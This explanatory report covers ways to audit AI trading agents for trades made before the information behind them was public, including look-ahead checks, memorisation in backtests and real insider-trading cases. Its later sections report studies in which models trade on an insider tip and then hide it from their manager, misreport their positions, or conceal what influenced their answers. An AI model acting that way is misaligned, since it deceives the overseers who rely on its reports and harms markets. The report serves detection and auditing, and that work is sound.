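Istra Foods announced its factory on a page marked 15:03. Depending on how the site rounds its times, the page could have appeared any time between 15:02:30 and 15:04:00, so the agent may have decided up to 41 seconds before publication or up to 51 seconds after it. The agent got the item from a supplier that receives announcements under embargo, so the fact that the agent had read it doesn't prove it was public. The website's server log would probably settle whether the decision or the publication came first.

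### Where matching breaks

Sometimes no single source contains a fact because the agent worked it out from several. For example, an agent may write that a company's debt is now three times its yearly earnings, having taken the debt from a filing in March and the earnings from one in May. An analyst may not publish the ratio until June, but anyone could have calculated it in May. The fact's first public time is therefore when the last input was published. This only works if the log contains the inputs, since otherwise an operator could explain away any leak as a deduction.

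**Rumours before confirmation.** A newspaper reports at 9:30 that two companies are in talks, the agent buys at 9:40, and the companies announce a deal at 10:41. If the agent's evening report cites "the agreed merger", the trade appears to have come an hour before the news behind it, although the agent may have acted on the public rumour and picked up the word "agreed" later. Saving the reason before the order is placed avoids this problem. If the reason saved at 9:40 says "agreed", the agent either overstated the rumour or had information the newspaper hadn't reported, and the text in its input should show which of these happened.

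**Corrected figures.** A company reports revenue of $2.31 billion on Monday and corrects it to $2.13 billion on Wednesday. An agent that traded on Tuesday and cites $2.13 billion may have seen the correction early or swapped two digits. If its input on Tuesday contained only the original figure, a copying mistake is far more likely.

An agent that always cites "strong fundamentals" can never fail the check, because that reason is too vague to date. The operator can prevent this by requiring each reason to include the exact fact, the log entry it came from and, for trades based on prices, the indicator and its value. Reviewers should also report how many claims they could not date, because a low number of early trades means little if most of the reasons were too vague to check.

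Feng and colleagues' system avoids much of the matching by not relying on a written reason. Models only answer multiple-choice questions about each news item, and ordinary code turns their answers into positions. The code can then produce a "decision card" that splits a position into contributions that add up exactly to the total, with each news contribution linked to a particular item. When the researchers planted false news, the planted item ranked first on the cards in 88% of the attacks that moved the portfolio. An agent that writes its own orders has no equivalent card, because its positions are not calculated as a sum of contributions.

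### AStockArena: checking reasons against the record

*AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trading agents use their sources properly. Each of 13 models received a simulated account of one million yuan to trade ten stocks from the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. From 2 March to 30 June 2026, the models could trade at 10:30, 11:30 and 14:00 each day, which made 246 decisions per model and 3,198 in total. They all received the same prices, news and company announcements.

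The audit first had to establish what each agent had actually traded, because an agent may report buying a million shares after ordering a hundred thousand. For each share, the software computed

change in position = shares held after the decision − shares held before it.

It checked this number against the recorded purchases and sales, then compared it with the agent's report, the agent's order and the simulated exchange's reply. Qwen3 235B did worst on this check, with reports that did not match the account in 25.0% of the decision windows in which it traded. A timing review needs the same step, because a reason given for a purchase that never happened has no decision time to compare with the source's publication time.

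There were eight checks altogether, of which two concerned evidence:

- **Misused citation.** Did the agent invent or distort what a source contained, or cite a source that contradicted its reasoning or the direction of its trade? A wrong title alone didn't count as an invention.
- **Omitted fact.** Did the agent leave out, or only partly deal with, an important fact that was available when it decided? Citing a company's revenue growth while ignoring large losses in the same document would count. Mentioning the losses and explaining why they didn't matter would not.

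To keep the omission check from becoming a test of whether the agent agreed with them, the annotators listed the important facts for each share before they saw the agent's report, its trade or the later share price, and then froze the list. A timing review could do something similar by having one person date the facts without knowing when the agent traded. That person would not be tempted to stop searching as soon as they found evidence for or against the agent.

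Two of the paper's authors independently annotated 1,384 trades, and two outside practitioners joined them to settle disagreements. GPT-6 Pro and GPT-6 Astra then judged the same trades after seeing nine solved examples. The comparison below excludes those nine. The figures in brackets are Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Check | Two annotators with each other | GPT-6 Pro with the final labels | GPT-6 Astra with the final labels |
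|---|---|---|---|
| Misused citation | 95.78% (0.895) | 89.02% (0.751) | 86.84% (0.707) |
| Omitted fact | 97.09% (0.945) | 98.40% (0.970) | 96.07% (0.926) |
| Average of the four judgment-based checks | 95.77% (0.814) | 93.78% (0.755) | 91.62% (0.773) |

People had already found the omitted facts and the models received a fixed list of them, so the models' results on this task are less impressive than they look. On citations, which require a judge to compare the agent's wording with the source, GPT-6 Pro disagreed with the final label in about one in nine trades and GPT-6 Astra in about one in eight. Models could sort thousands of stated reasons this way, but a person should read the source before accusing anyone.

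The agents traded in 1,070 of the annotated decision windows. Annotators confirmed a misused citation or an omitted fact in 678 of those windows (63.36%), and in another 36 (3.36%) the records were insufficient to tell. Liu and colleagues count both groups as gaps, 714 windows in total (66.73%), because neither kind of trade has fully verified support. That is reasonable for an audit of record quality, but a timing review should never count undetermined cases as early trades, because calling a trade early is an accusation that the records need to support.

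The omission check flagged 613 of the 1,384 trades and the citation check flagged 399, including 163 flagged by both. At least one check flagged 849 trades, or about 61%. Evidence gaps ranged from 49.1% of trading windows for GPT-5.2 to 80.0% for Qwen3 235B. (GPT-5.1 never traded.) Liu and colleagues later ran a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, on the same historical data. It described all its trades and its account correctly, but 41 of its 96 trades had evidence gaps.

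Removing the trades with evidence gaps and replaying the rest raised the models' average return by 8.86 percentage points. Removing the same numbers of purchases and sales at random raised it by 5.32 points on average, and the 8.86-point gain was within the range that random removal produced. The study therefore gives little reason to think that badly supported trades lose more money than other trades.

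AStockArena did not test for early trades. The software gave the agents only news and announcements published before each decision, so they had no unpublished documents to trade on. Its audit measures whether agents represent public sources fairly, which an agent could do while also trading on a leak.

### Refusing information that isn't public yet

AStockArena's restriction on inputs is a way to prevent early trades. Before each model call, the operator's software can compare every item's first public time with the current time and hold back anything not yet public. To allow for clock error, it should hold each item until its latest possible publication time has passed. For most agents, this would add a delay of about a second.

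Feng and colleagues built a stricter version. Their agents share information only through stored records that nobody can change. Besides meeting the weekly cutoff, a record must come from a component the agent is allowed to read, and its trustworthiness label must be one the agent is cleared to see.

In live trading, the filter depends on the time attached to each item. If the software stamps documents with their arrival time, a leaked merger agreement that arrives at 9:50 will pass at 9:51, even though it hasn't been published. The software must instead use the publication time, confirmed by a public source, and should block items that have no such source. This will also block some legitimate material, such as research the operator has paid for, unless a person approves it.

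### Proving that no later information gets in

Filtering incoming data by date doesn't help if the trading program then mixes up the dates. In July 2026, Fonseca asked when software can prove, without running a trading program, that no later information can reach a decision. He adapted an idea from computer security called non-interference. A program has this property if two runs with the same public inputs always produce the same public outputs, whatever the secret inputs are. Fonseca treated future data as the secret inputs.

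Write *x* ≈ₜ *y* if two sets of inputs agree on everything available by time *t*. A program is free of look-ahead if, for every time *t* and every such pair,

*x* ≈ₜ *y* implies decisionₜ(*x*) = decisionₜ(*y*).

Fonseca's checker doesn't try out pairs of inputs. It reads the program and works out, for every value, the latest time at which any data behind that value became available:

- A calculation takes the latest time among its ingredients.
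- Giving a value an earlier label doesn't change the time the checker has worked out.
- A lookup of the data "as it stood at time A" gets the time A, because such a lookup can't return anything later.
- A decision at time *t* passes only if the time for everything behind it is no later than *t*.

The third-quarter results in the earlier example are listed under 30 September but were published on 24 October. A program that uses them on 5 October fails the check even if it labels them "30 September", because the checker records 24 October as their publication date. If the program retrieves the latest results available on 5 October, it gets the second-quarter figures and passes.

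The check works only when the source and its schedule determine when information became available, as they do for filings, closing prices and official statistics. Fonseca proves that any program the checker then accepts is free of look-ahead, provided the source times are right. Checking time grows roughly in proportion to the program's length, which he confirmed for programs of 10 to 100,000 steps, but very convoluted rules for combining availability times slow the check sharply.

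If a trading program may compute availability from the data itself, no method can correctly decide for every program whether it leaks. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no general procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. Suppose a trading program simulates another program step by step, looking up data as of the present until the other program finishes, and then looking up data as of tomorrow. It leaks only if the other program finishes, so a perfect leak checker would solve the halting problem. Fonseca's construction instead changes the label on a future value. It assumes that a value labelled as unavailable can't affect a decision, but his rules for running programs don't enforce this. Using a lookup avoids that gap. Software can still find a leak by searching long enough, but in general it can't certify that there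 isn't one.

Fonseca tested the checker on 53 small programs, 33 with planted leaks and 20 without. It caught all 33 leaks. The method that compares pairs of runs missed 18 because it tried the wrong moments or changed the future data in ways that didn't alter the decision. A method that compares results across shifted windows of data missed all 33. Neither of these two methods gave a false alarm, but the checker wrongly rejected 15 of the 20 clean programs. All 15 read a future value but then ignored it or cancelled it out, for example by subtracting it from itself. The checker doesn't look inside calculations, so it treats any future value a program reads as affecting the decision.

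Fonseca designed the programs to be difficult, so these rates don't indicate how often real trading software leaks or how often the checker would reject it. The checker caught all 33 leaks, but with so few, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 9%. The proof matters more than the score because it covers every program the checker accepts.

The proof assumes that the source times are correct. If a supplier stamps a leaked document as public, the checker will treat it as public. The proof also applies only to programs written in Fonseca's small language or faithfully translated into it, and most trading software is neither. Nor does it cover what the model learned in training. In a historical test, the model's training data may include how the share price moved next. That can't happen in live trading, but an operator could train the model on confidential documents, and neither the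 checker nor the read log would show it.

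## What an early trade can mean

If a trade is early, the agent had the fact before the public did, the fact wasn't the reason for the trade, or one of the times is wrong. The table lists eight explanations, using the example of the agent that decided to buy at 10:01 and cited a merger announced at 10:41.

| Explanation | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| A leak or unauthorised access | The merger is in the agent's input before 10:01, from a source closed to the public |
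| An earlier public source that the reviewer missed | The merger is in the input, and anyone could have got it from the same place at that time |
| A wrong timestamp | Other events stamped by the same clock or supplier are off by a similar amount |
| A reason written or rewritten after the trade | The reason saved before the order doesn't mention the merger |
| An invented citation that later came true | The saved reason mentions the merger, nothing in the input does, and the cited source didn't exist |
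| A correct forecast of a scheduled event | The saved reason describes the event as expected, and many of the agent's other forecasts were wrong |
| An order placed for another purpose | The order follows a schedule or rule that existed before the news |
| The model's memory, in tests on past data | The agent does worse on events after its training ended, or when it can't tell which company it is trading |

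More than one of these explanations can apply to the same trade, so finding a faulty clock doesn't rule out a leak. Searching the read log for the merger is the quickest way to narrow the list.

### When the fact was in the agent's input

If news of the merger appears in the agent's input before 10:01, the log should also record which tool supplied it and from what address. The reviewer then checks whether a member of the public could have got it from that address at the same time. A page that anyone could open on the company's website is an earlier public source, while a draft from a law firm's document system is a leak.

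The tool calls also show how the agent got the item. If the agent requested the page itself, perhaps by guessing its address as somebody did with the OBR's forecast, the operator may not have known about it. If the agent received the item without requesting it, a person or another program must have sent it.

Market data can also help show whether an earlier public source was missed. If a large company's merger had been public since 9:55, other traders would normally have reacted, so a price that stayed flat until 10:41 makes a missed source less likely. A price that jumped at 9:56 is harder to interpret, because traders could have been reacting to a public notice or to a leak that reached several of them.

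The reviewer has already allowed for ordinary clock error, so a wrong timestamp here reflects a larger error, such as a time zone mistake or a supplier overwriting publication times when it edits an item. Such faults usually affect many items. If an agent normally trades within five minutes after news becomes public, and its supplier's times are an hour late, its margins will cluster between minus 60 and minus 55 minutes. Margins from leaks should vary more, because they depend on when each document was leaked.

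### When the fact wasn't in the input

If a complete log has no trace of the merger before 10:01, nobody leaked the merger to the agent through its input, and the reviewer has to work out how it got into the agent's stated reason. A reason saved and sealed before the order is usually enough to work this out. If the sealed reason is rising prices and only the 16:30 report mentions a merger, the agent added the merger afterwards.

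If the saved version already mentions the merger, the agent may have invented the report. Language models sometimes cite sources that don't exist, and a few of these inventions will come true by luck. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 agents, each agent invents one takeover report a week, and one in 2,000 of the companies named receives a bid within days. About one invention would then come true every two weeks. A reviewer can look for the cited article and count the inventions that never came true. An agent that writes "takeover interest" may have guessed luckily, but if it writes "$40 a share" 40 minutes before a bid at $40, an incomplete log is the more likely explanation.

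Forecasts mostly concern scheduled events. Companies announce the dates of their results in advance, so an agent can buy two days before the results because it expects a good quarter. If the agent then shortens "expected strong results" to "strong results" in its monthly report, the margin is minus two days even though the agent had no inside information.

Real forecasts are often wrong. Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, tested agents built on five models before 598 scheduled earnings announcements, and none did better than simple rules such as buying before every announcement. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Luna received only a share's ticker symbol and the dates. For announcements after its training ended, it correctly predicted whether the share would beat the market 53.3% of the time. An agent with that success rate would get at least nine out of ten predictions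 right only about 1.8% of the time. If an agent has such a record, the reviewer should look more closely at its sources.

Some early orders have nothing to do with the news. An agent may buy the same share every Monday, or trade to restore its portfolio to fixed proportions. Such orders follow an existing rule and usually come with similar orders for other companies' shares. If the agent bought shares in thirty companies in the same minute, in its usual amounts, and one of them then received a takeover bid, the timing was probably luck. The rule doesn't explain the trade if the agent bought shares in that company only, and ten times as many as usual.

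### The model's memory in tests on past data

A researcher who runs a 2026 model on simulated dates in 2022 may give it only news published before each date, but the model may have seen the quarter's results in training. The agent can then cite those results weeks before their publication, even though its read log contains nothing published after the simulated date. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) cites evidence that models can recite exact S&P 500 prices from their training period.

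Wang measured how much this helps in a test covering 56 large US companies in 2020, 2022 and 2026. An audit of the inputs found nothing published after the decision. Each agent made every decision twice, once with the company's name and once "blind", with names, products and dates hidden. Wang also compared events before and after each model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends.

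Given only the ticker and dates, GPT-5.6 Luna predicted the direction of 59.2% of announcements before its cutoff and 53.3% after it. An agent built on a Gemini model earned 0.326% per announcement before the model's cutoff when it had the names, and lost 0.255% after it.

Xu and colleagues point out that a difference between two periods doesn't prove memory, because market conditions change as well. In Wang's data, buying before every announcement earned 0.181% per announcement, but nearly all of that came from 2020, long before the models' cutoffs. An agent that always bought would therefore have looked better on old events without remembering anything. The blind runs help because they cover the same events in the same markets. The Gemini agent's gain appeared only when it had the names, which makes memory the best explanation.

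However, hiding a company's name does not always stop a model from identifying it. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial models identified the hidden company in 62% to 74% of cases, against a baseline of 28%. An agent that does well on blind tests may therefore still be relying on memory.

A more reliable test uses events from after the model's training cutoff. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), a measure of how much Llama 3.3 70B remembered of past outcomes fell to about zero in the year after its December 2023 cutoff. But the cutoff can be uncertain. *MemTrial* (2026) lists Claude Haiku 4.5's training data as running to July 2025 but its reliable knowledge as ending in February 2025. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) cites findings that a model's effective cutoff can be months earlier than the date its vendor reports. A test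 should use events later than every cutoff date given for the model, since the model may or may not have learned about events between those dates.

Another approach is to train models only on text from before a given date. *DatedGPT* (2026) compared such models with versions that were also trained on later text. For one model, the later text raised the average return of a portfolio based on its signals from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent). Two other models also improved, but a fourth, ChronoGPT, did not.

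Few researchers report enough to rule out the model's memory as the cause of an early trade. Of the 16 papers in Xu and colleagues' review to which the question applied, 11 disclosed nothing about what the model might remember. If an agent in a historical test cites a fact before it was published, and its inputs contain nothing published after the simulated time, memory is a much more likely explanation than a leak.

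### The newswire hackers

In 2015, US authorities charged hackers in an unusually well-documented case of early trading on real leaks. From 2010 to 2015, the hackers broke into three newswires, Business Wire, Marketwired and PR Newswire, and took earnings releases that companies had uploaded but the newswires had not yet published. Traders bought the releases and typically had a few hours to use them before the market closed. On 17 October 2013, for example, traders with a stolen release traded shares in Align Technology at around $45. The company's results came out that evening, and the shares closed the next day at $57.98.

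Akey, Grégoire and Martineau (2022), in *Price revelation from insider trading*, treated the scheme as a natural experiment. A company normally uses only one newswire, and the hackers gained and lost access to each newswire at different times. According to a 2019 draft of the study, the hackers could read Marketwired's releases early from 2010 to 2013, PR Newswire's on and off from 2010 to 2012, and Business Wire's for half of 2015. The researchers could therefore compare announcements the hackers could read early with those they couldn't.

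They measured the news in each announcement as

surprise = (earnings per share − analysts' forecast) / share price five days earlier.

Akey and colleagues then estimated how strongly share prices responded overnight, after the results came out, across 43,687 announcements. Among announcements on the same date, a surprise worth 1% of the share price moved an unexposed share by about 1.43% overnight and an exposed share by about 1.21%, or 15% less. The simplest explanation is that the hackers' customers had already moved the price part of the way during the afternoon.

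The 15% is an average over all exposed announcements, including many that the ring may not have traded. The researchers used court records to identify 724 that it did trade. For the events the SEC reported, the price already reflected as much as half of the news.

Some market statistics detected the trading and others missed it:

| Higher when the hackers had access | No clear difference |
|---|---|
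| Share volume and turnover | Order imbalance (how far buying exceeds selling, or the reverse) |
| Option volume | Price impact of trades |
| Effective spread, a measure of what traders pay to trade immediately | Quoted spread, the gap between the advertised buying and selling prices |
| Realised spread, the part of that cost that dealers keep | |

The differences appeared in the afternoon, when the traders were most active, but not in the morning, before the hackers typically had the releases. This makes it unlikely that the exposed companies' shares were just more heavily traded in general.

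Proving who was responsible required evidence beyond statistics. The police arrested one of the hackers in Mexico. The SEC and FINRA developed software to find suspicious price movements before announcements and trace the accounts behind them. The traders had spread their orders over many accounts, but the owners were often relatives or friends. Customers had also sent the hackers "shopping lists" of companies whose releases they wanted.

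A reviewer can look for the same pattern in a trading agent's early trades. If a breach at one newswire explains the trades, they should involve that newswire's clients, fall between upload and release, and stop when the newswire closes the breach. A slow clock on the agent's server would make trades look earlier than they were, whichever newswire carried the news.

Known cases can give a distorted picture of illegal trading. The announcements in the court cases involved larger companies, followed by more analysts, than the other exposed announcements did. The traders may have preferred such companies, or prosecutors may have chosen the cases easiest to prove.

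### How early illegal trades usually are

Most insiders have more time before the news comes out than the hackers' customers did. In *Chasing Private Information* (2017), Kacperczyk and Pagnotta collected 5,058 trades in 615 companies from SEC insider dealing cases. On average, the news came out about seven days after the insider's first trade. Their later paper, *Becker Meets Kyle* (2019), used over 5,000 trades in 840 companies and found an average of 28 days between the tip and the announcement.

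About a fifth of the insiders in the later study didn't split their trades over time. Among those who did, the median trader spread them over 71% of the time between the tip and the announcement. That would be about 20 days out of 28, which is hard to reconcile with an average of seven days from first trade to publication. The papers use different samples, and a few very long cases can raise an average, so it is safest to say only that insiders usually trade days or weeks before publication.

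A reviewer who looks only at the hour before each announcement will therefore miss most trading of this kind. But extending the search to a month catches many more harmless trades. An agent that trades a share every day will have bought or sold it in the month before every announcement the company makes. The size of a trade can help distinguish insider trades from harmless ones. On days when insiders traded, they accounted for more than 10% of all trading in the shares and more than 30% in the options.

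The market signals also differ from those in the newswire case. Quoted spreads were narrower than usual on days when Kacperczyk and Pagnotta's insiders traded, although standard theory predicts that dealers widen them to protect themselves. Insiders with several weeks to act may choose days when trading is cheap, which the hackers' customers couldn't do. That can't be the full explanation, because spreads were also narrower when the insider got the information no more than three trading days before publication.

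Both papers cover only insiders the SEC pursued. If the SEC found them by looking for unusual volume, the studies would exaggerate how unusual volume normally is when insiders trade. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta compared cases that began with a whistleblower's tip to the other cases and found no significant difference in the signals. This reduces the concern, but the insiders nobody caught may have traded differently.

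### What one alert is worth

As an invented example, suppose one trading agent in 1,000 receives leaked information, and a timing check flags 60% of such an agent's trades. Suppose it also flags 2% of other agents' trades because of missed sources, bad timestamps and the other harmless explanations.

If we check one trade from each of 100,000 agents, and 100 of the agents have leaks, the check flags 60 of those 100 and 1,998 of the other 99,900. So only 60 of the 2,058 flagged agents, or 2.9%, have a leak. A flag makes a leak about 29 times as likely as before, but still very unlikely.

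Bayes' theorem gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds of a leak after an alert = odds before × (detection rate / false-alarm rate).

Here the odds of a leak after one alert are 1/999 × 0.60/0.02 = 0.03. Each further alert multiplies the odds by 30, provided the false alarms are independent. If the check flags two trades out of two, the probability of a leak is 47.4%, and if it flags three out of three, 96.4%.

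The starting odds still matter. If only one agent in 100,000 has a leak, the probability of a leak after three alerts in three trades is 21%. Trades that pass the check are evidence against a leak, because a leaking agent passes 40% of the time and other agents pass 98% of the time. If the reviewer checks ten trades and flags three, the probability of a leak is only 4.9% with the original base rate of one in 1,000. Anyone who cites three early trades in an accusation should therefore also report how many trades the reviewer checked.

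The calculation is very different if the false alarms have a common cause. Suppose one in 100 of the agents without leaks uses a news feed whose timestamps are late, so the check flags every trade that agent makes. The other 99 have a false-alarm rate of about 1%, so the overall rate is still 2%.

| Early trades, with every checked trade early | Probability of a leak if false alarms are independent | Probability of a leak if some agents have a faulty feed |
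|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 47.4% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 96.4% | 2.1% |

An agent with a leak has a 0.6³ = 21.6% chance of three alerts in three trades. An agent without a leak has about a 1% chance, nearly all of it from the faulty feed. Three alerts are now slightly weaker evidence of a leak than one, because the faulty feed causes an alert on every trade, while a leak causes one only 60% of the time.

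The reviewer can fix this by dating the three items again from their original sources. If the feed's times are right, a faulty feed can no longer explain the alerts, and the probability of a leak rises to 99.5%. The reviewer can therefore learn more from checking one shared timestamp source than from finding several more early trades that rely on it.

### The 2026 trades before presidential announcements

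In spring 2026, traders placed several very large bets shortly before statements by President Donald Trump, mostly about the US war with Iran. The BBC compared trading volumes with the times of his statements and found repeated spikes hours or even minutes beforehand, according to Bernama's *BBC Questions Unusual Financial Trading Ahead Of Trump Statements* (2026).

According to the BBC times given in Capitol Trades, traders began betting heavily on lower oil prices at 18:29 GMT on 9 March. At 19:16, 47 minutes later, a journalist posted on X that Trump had told CBS News the conflict was close to complete. But the interview must have taken place before the post, so some people already knew what Trump had said.

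The trades of 23 March came even closer to the news, about 15 minutes before Trump announced that he was calling off strikes on Iranian power plants. According to Anadolu Agency's *US market regulator appointee halted probe into oil trading* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, traders sold contracts for at least 6 million barrels of oil within two minutes, more than 8.5 times the usual volume, and traded over $2 billion of S&P 500 futures. The New Republic's *Trump Official Tries to Kill Report on Perfectly Timed Oil Trades* puts the trades at 6:49 am and says they were bets that oil would fall and the share index would rise. After the announcement, oil fell by up to 14% and shares rose.

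Raw Story's *Allegations fly as Trump announcements tied to potential insider trading schemes* reports that some analysts think the pattern the BBC found looks like illegal insider trading, while others think traders have become better at anticipating Trump. The size and speed of the March trades favour insider trading, as does the success of both bets on the same news. But Trump had backed down from threats often enough for a trader to bet that he would do it again. Tim Skirrow of the research firm Energy Aspects told Bloomberg that someone "got very lucky or knew something". He leaves out the possibility of a good forecast, though a forecast doesn't easily explain why so much of the trading fell within two minutes.

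Three researchers tested whether the pattern could be chance. The Conversation's *The market moves before Trump posts* describes their analysis of 1,341 of Trump's social media posts from 25 January to 8 April:

1. They looked for unusual trading in the 30 minutes before each post.
2. They compared it with similar periods without a post, in case trading was always heavier at that time of day.
3. They repeated every test with the post times moved forward by 24 hours, which should make any real connection disappear.

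Fifteen events passed all three steps, and the researchers estimated the probability of such extreme patterns arising by chance at around one in a billion. They say this doesn't prove insider trading. Other researchers have not yet reviewed the work.

The one-in-a-billion figure makes coincidence a poor explanation, but it isn't the probability that the traders were innocent. Leaks, good forecasting and a common cause would all produce a pattern that isn't chance. For example, if reports of progress in peace talks reached traders at 6:45 and also prompted Trump to post at 7:04, the trades would come before the post without anyone having seen it. Moving the post times by a day wouldn't detect a common cause like this, because the reports and the post belong to the same morning.

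Some traders may also have seen the posts themselves early. Protos' *Did insiders short oil before Trump backed down on Iran?* claims that the parent company of Truth Social, where Trump posts, charges $60,000 to $100,000 a month for a feed that delivers his posts early. Such a feed could explain trades placed a moment before a post, but to explain those of 23 March, it would have had to deliver the post about 15 minutes early.

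Sen, Prentice and Shah (2026), in *US probes suspicious oil trades made before Trump Iran pivots, source says*, reported on 15 April that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, was examining the trades. TRACE International's *Questions Mount Over an Investigation of Oil Futures Trades* (2026) adds that the Justice Department was reported in May to be investigating too, and puts the total value of the suspicious oil trades at over $2.6 billion.

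In October, Bloomberg reported that CFTC analysts had identified participants in the March trades and referred the matter to the enforcement division, the usual step before a full investigation. Mel Gunewardena, an adviser to the commission's chairman, Michael Selig, then reportedly told a supervisor to retract the referral and took over the analysis. A CFTC official said the original findings focused on the US and that markets abroad needed a broader review. Selig later said the enforcement division was examining the trading, but he didn't name any traders or say whether investigators had found violations, according to UA.News' *CFTC probes sale of futures for 6 million barrels in two minutes*. TRACE International reported on 19 November that the CFTC's head of enforcement says the investigation is still open.

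## Information the agent read but did not mention

Suppose an agent reads an email at 11:02 on Tuesday revealing that Halvard Lines, an invented shipping company, will accept a takeover bid on Thursday. The agent buys the shares at 11:20, citing a port contract that Halvard announced a week earlier. The contract is real and the agent had read about it before deciding, so the margin is about plus seven days and the stated reason counts as consistent.

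The main limit of the timing check is that it dates only the facts an agent cites. An agent that trades on a tip will pass if it cites public news from before the order, and most large companies have published something encouraging in the past month. A reviewer has to search everything the agent read to find the tip, and then work out whether it affected the trade.

### A merger tip beside a public "hold" recommendation

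*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) measures how often language models trade on a tip and hide it. It reuses a simulation that Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues built in 2023. In the simulation, a model manages a portfolio and receives a public recommendation to hold a company's shares and a private tip that the company is about to announce a merger. The model decides whether to trade and reports its reasons to a manager, who then asks it directly whether it knew about the merger. No prompt tells the model to use the tip or to hide it.

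The study tested seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download), each both alone and in a team of three. In a team, one agent gathered information, the second recommended a strategy, and the third made the decision and wrote the report. The researchers combined four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, with five kinds of pressure, and ran every combination 100 times with each model, for a total of 14,000 single-agent runs and 14,000 team runs.

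| | Single agents | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip (all runs) | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the tip in the report (runs that traded on it) | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept hiding it when asked directly (runs that hid it) | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three (all runs) | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Teams traded on the tip almost twice as often as single agents, but hid it at about the same rate after trading. A high risk of getting caught reduced trading by single agents to 22.1% of runs, but those that traded still hid the tip about 89% of the time. Ethical instructions helped single agents much more than teams. With these instructions, single agents did all three things in 7% of runs, compared with 37% for teams.

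In one run, Llama 3.1 70B wrote in its private reasoning that it had used insider information and had to answer without revealing this. It then told the manager that its algorithms had found potential in the shares "based on market trends and technical indicators". A timing check would classify that reason as undatable, or as consistent if the log contained a price calculation that supported it.

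Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, classified the runs. A person checked 700 of them and agreed with it every time, so misclassification is probably a small problem. A bigger problem is that the scenarios are fixed and simulated, and the models tested are well behind the best of 2026. The rates show that agents can pass a timing check in this way, but they aren't a reliable estimate of how often commercial trading agents will.

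Two stages of training reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. Onyame and colleagues first trained the models on general examples of honesty unrelated to trading. They then had each model write its own answers and trained it to bring its word probabilities closer to those of a small, honesty-trained model. The share of team runs that did all three things fell from 62% to 30% after the first stage and to 15% after the second.

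### Whether the model meant to deceive

A month earlier, in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) had argued that experiments of this kind don't show that the model itself intends to deceive. He imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the program trades and doesn't admit it. The result looks deceptive, but the program didn't produce the false report for its effect on anyone.

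His main objection to the 2023 simulation is that the prompt supplies the role, the pressure and the opportunity. He compares the model to a person reading from a misleading script that someone else wrote. The simulation's results also changed a lot with the instructions, which suggests the behaviour depended on the role. The same is true of the new study, where the share of single-agent runs that did all three things rose from 7% with ethical instructions to 60% with ruthless ones.

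Shkolnikov proposes comparing two falsehoods: denying a trade that happened and admitting to one that didn't. Only the first protects the agent's gains. If a model favours both equally, it is merely inaccurate, but if it favours only the first, the benefit of misleading the manager is probably affecting its answer. In his experiments with two model families, some deceptive-looking behaviour arose without a deceptive mechanism, but other tests showed that what the recipient knows can affect whether a model favours deceiving them.

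I don't think a reviewer needs to settle this.

The report to the manager is false whether or not the model intended it to be. An operator who gives an agent a profit target and a leaked document also puts it in much the same situation as the experimenters' prompt did.

### What models leave out of their explanations

Models also leave out what influenced them even when they are not playing a role. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 exam questions with misleading hints. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and Young searched the working and the answer separately for words acknowledging the hint. One type of hint was described as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, which makes it the study's closest equivalent to an insider tip.

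In 10,506 cases, a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. The model acknowledged the hint only in its working in 55.4% of these cases, in both its working and its answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. The share acknowledged only in the working was 62.7% for hints of the answer-key type. This share also varied by model, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

Many of the answers that didn't mention the hint were a single letter with no explanation. An agent that has to give a reason for each trade can't answer that way, so the cases where a model made up a justification are more relevant. On one medical question, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning supported a different answer from the hinted one, but the model gave the hinted answer and defended it with a biological mechanism that wasn't in its reasoning.

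The keyword search misses paraphrases, and it can match words such as "source" and "pattern" when they have nothing to do with the hint. Young also counted a model as influenced whenever its wrong answer matched the hint, so some models in the 11.8% may have made the same mistake without the hint. Even so, models mentioned the hint in their working in about 88% of cases but in their answers in only about a third, which is a good reason to save an agent's working with every order. Operators who rent closed models often can't do this, because the provider doesn't release the full working.

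In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Einstein. They then planted a sentence in the model's reasoning that told it to leave Einstein out. Some of these sentences gave a plausible reason and others an extreme one, such as hatred of humans. The expected name had appeared over 99% of the time, but with the planted sentence it appeared between 7% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and the type of reason. The researchers then asked the models why the name was missing.

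| Model | Disclosed the extreme reason | Disclosed the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

All three models disclosed the embarrassing reason less often than the respectable one, which suggests that an agent may not volunteer an illegal tip. However, DeepSeek-R1's figures may be too low. The paper describes the question in one place as a follow-up to changed answers only, and in another as a follow-up to all 30,000 altered samples. If it followed all of them, DeepSeek-R1 often had nothing to disclose, because it kept the expected name in 44% of the plausible cases.

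### Incomplete explanations can still be faithful

Zaman and Srivastava think researchers have read too much into such omissions (*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, 2025). A few sentences can't describe a model's whole calculation, so an explanation may be incomplete and still reflect how the model reached its answer.

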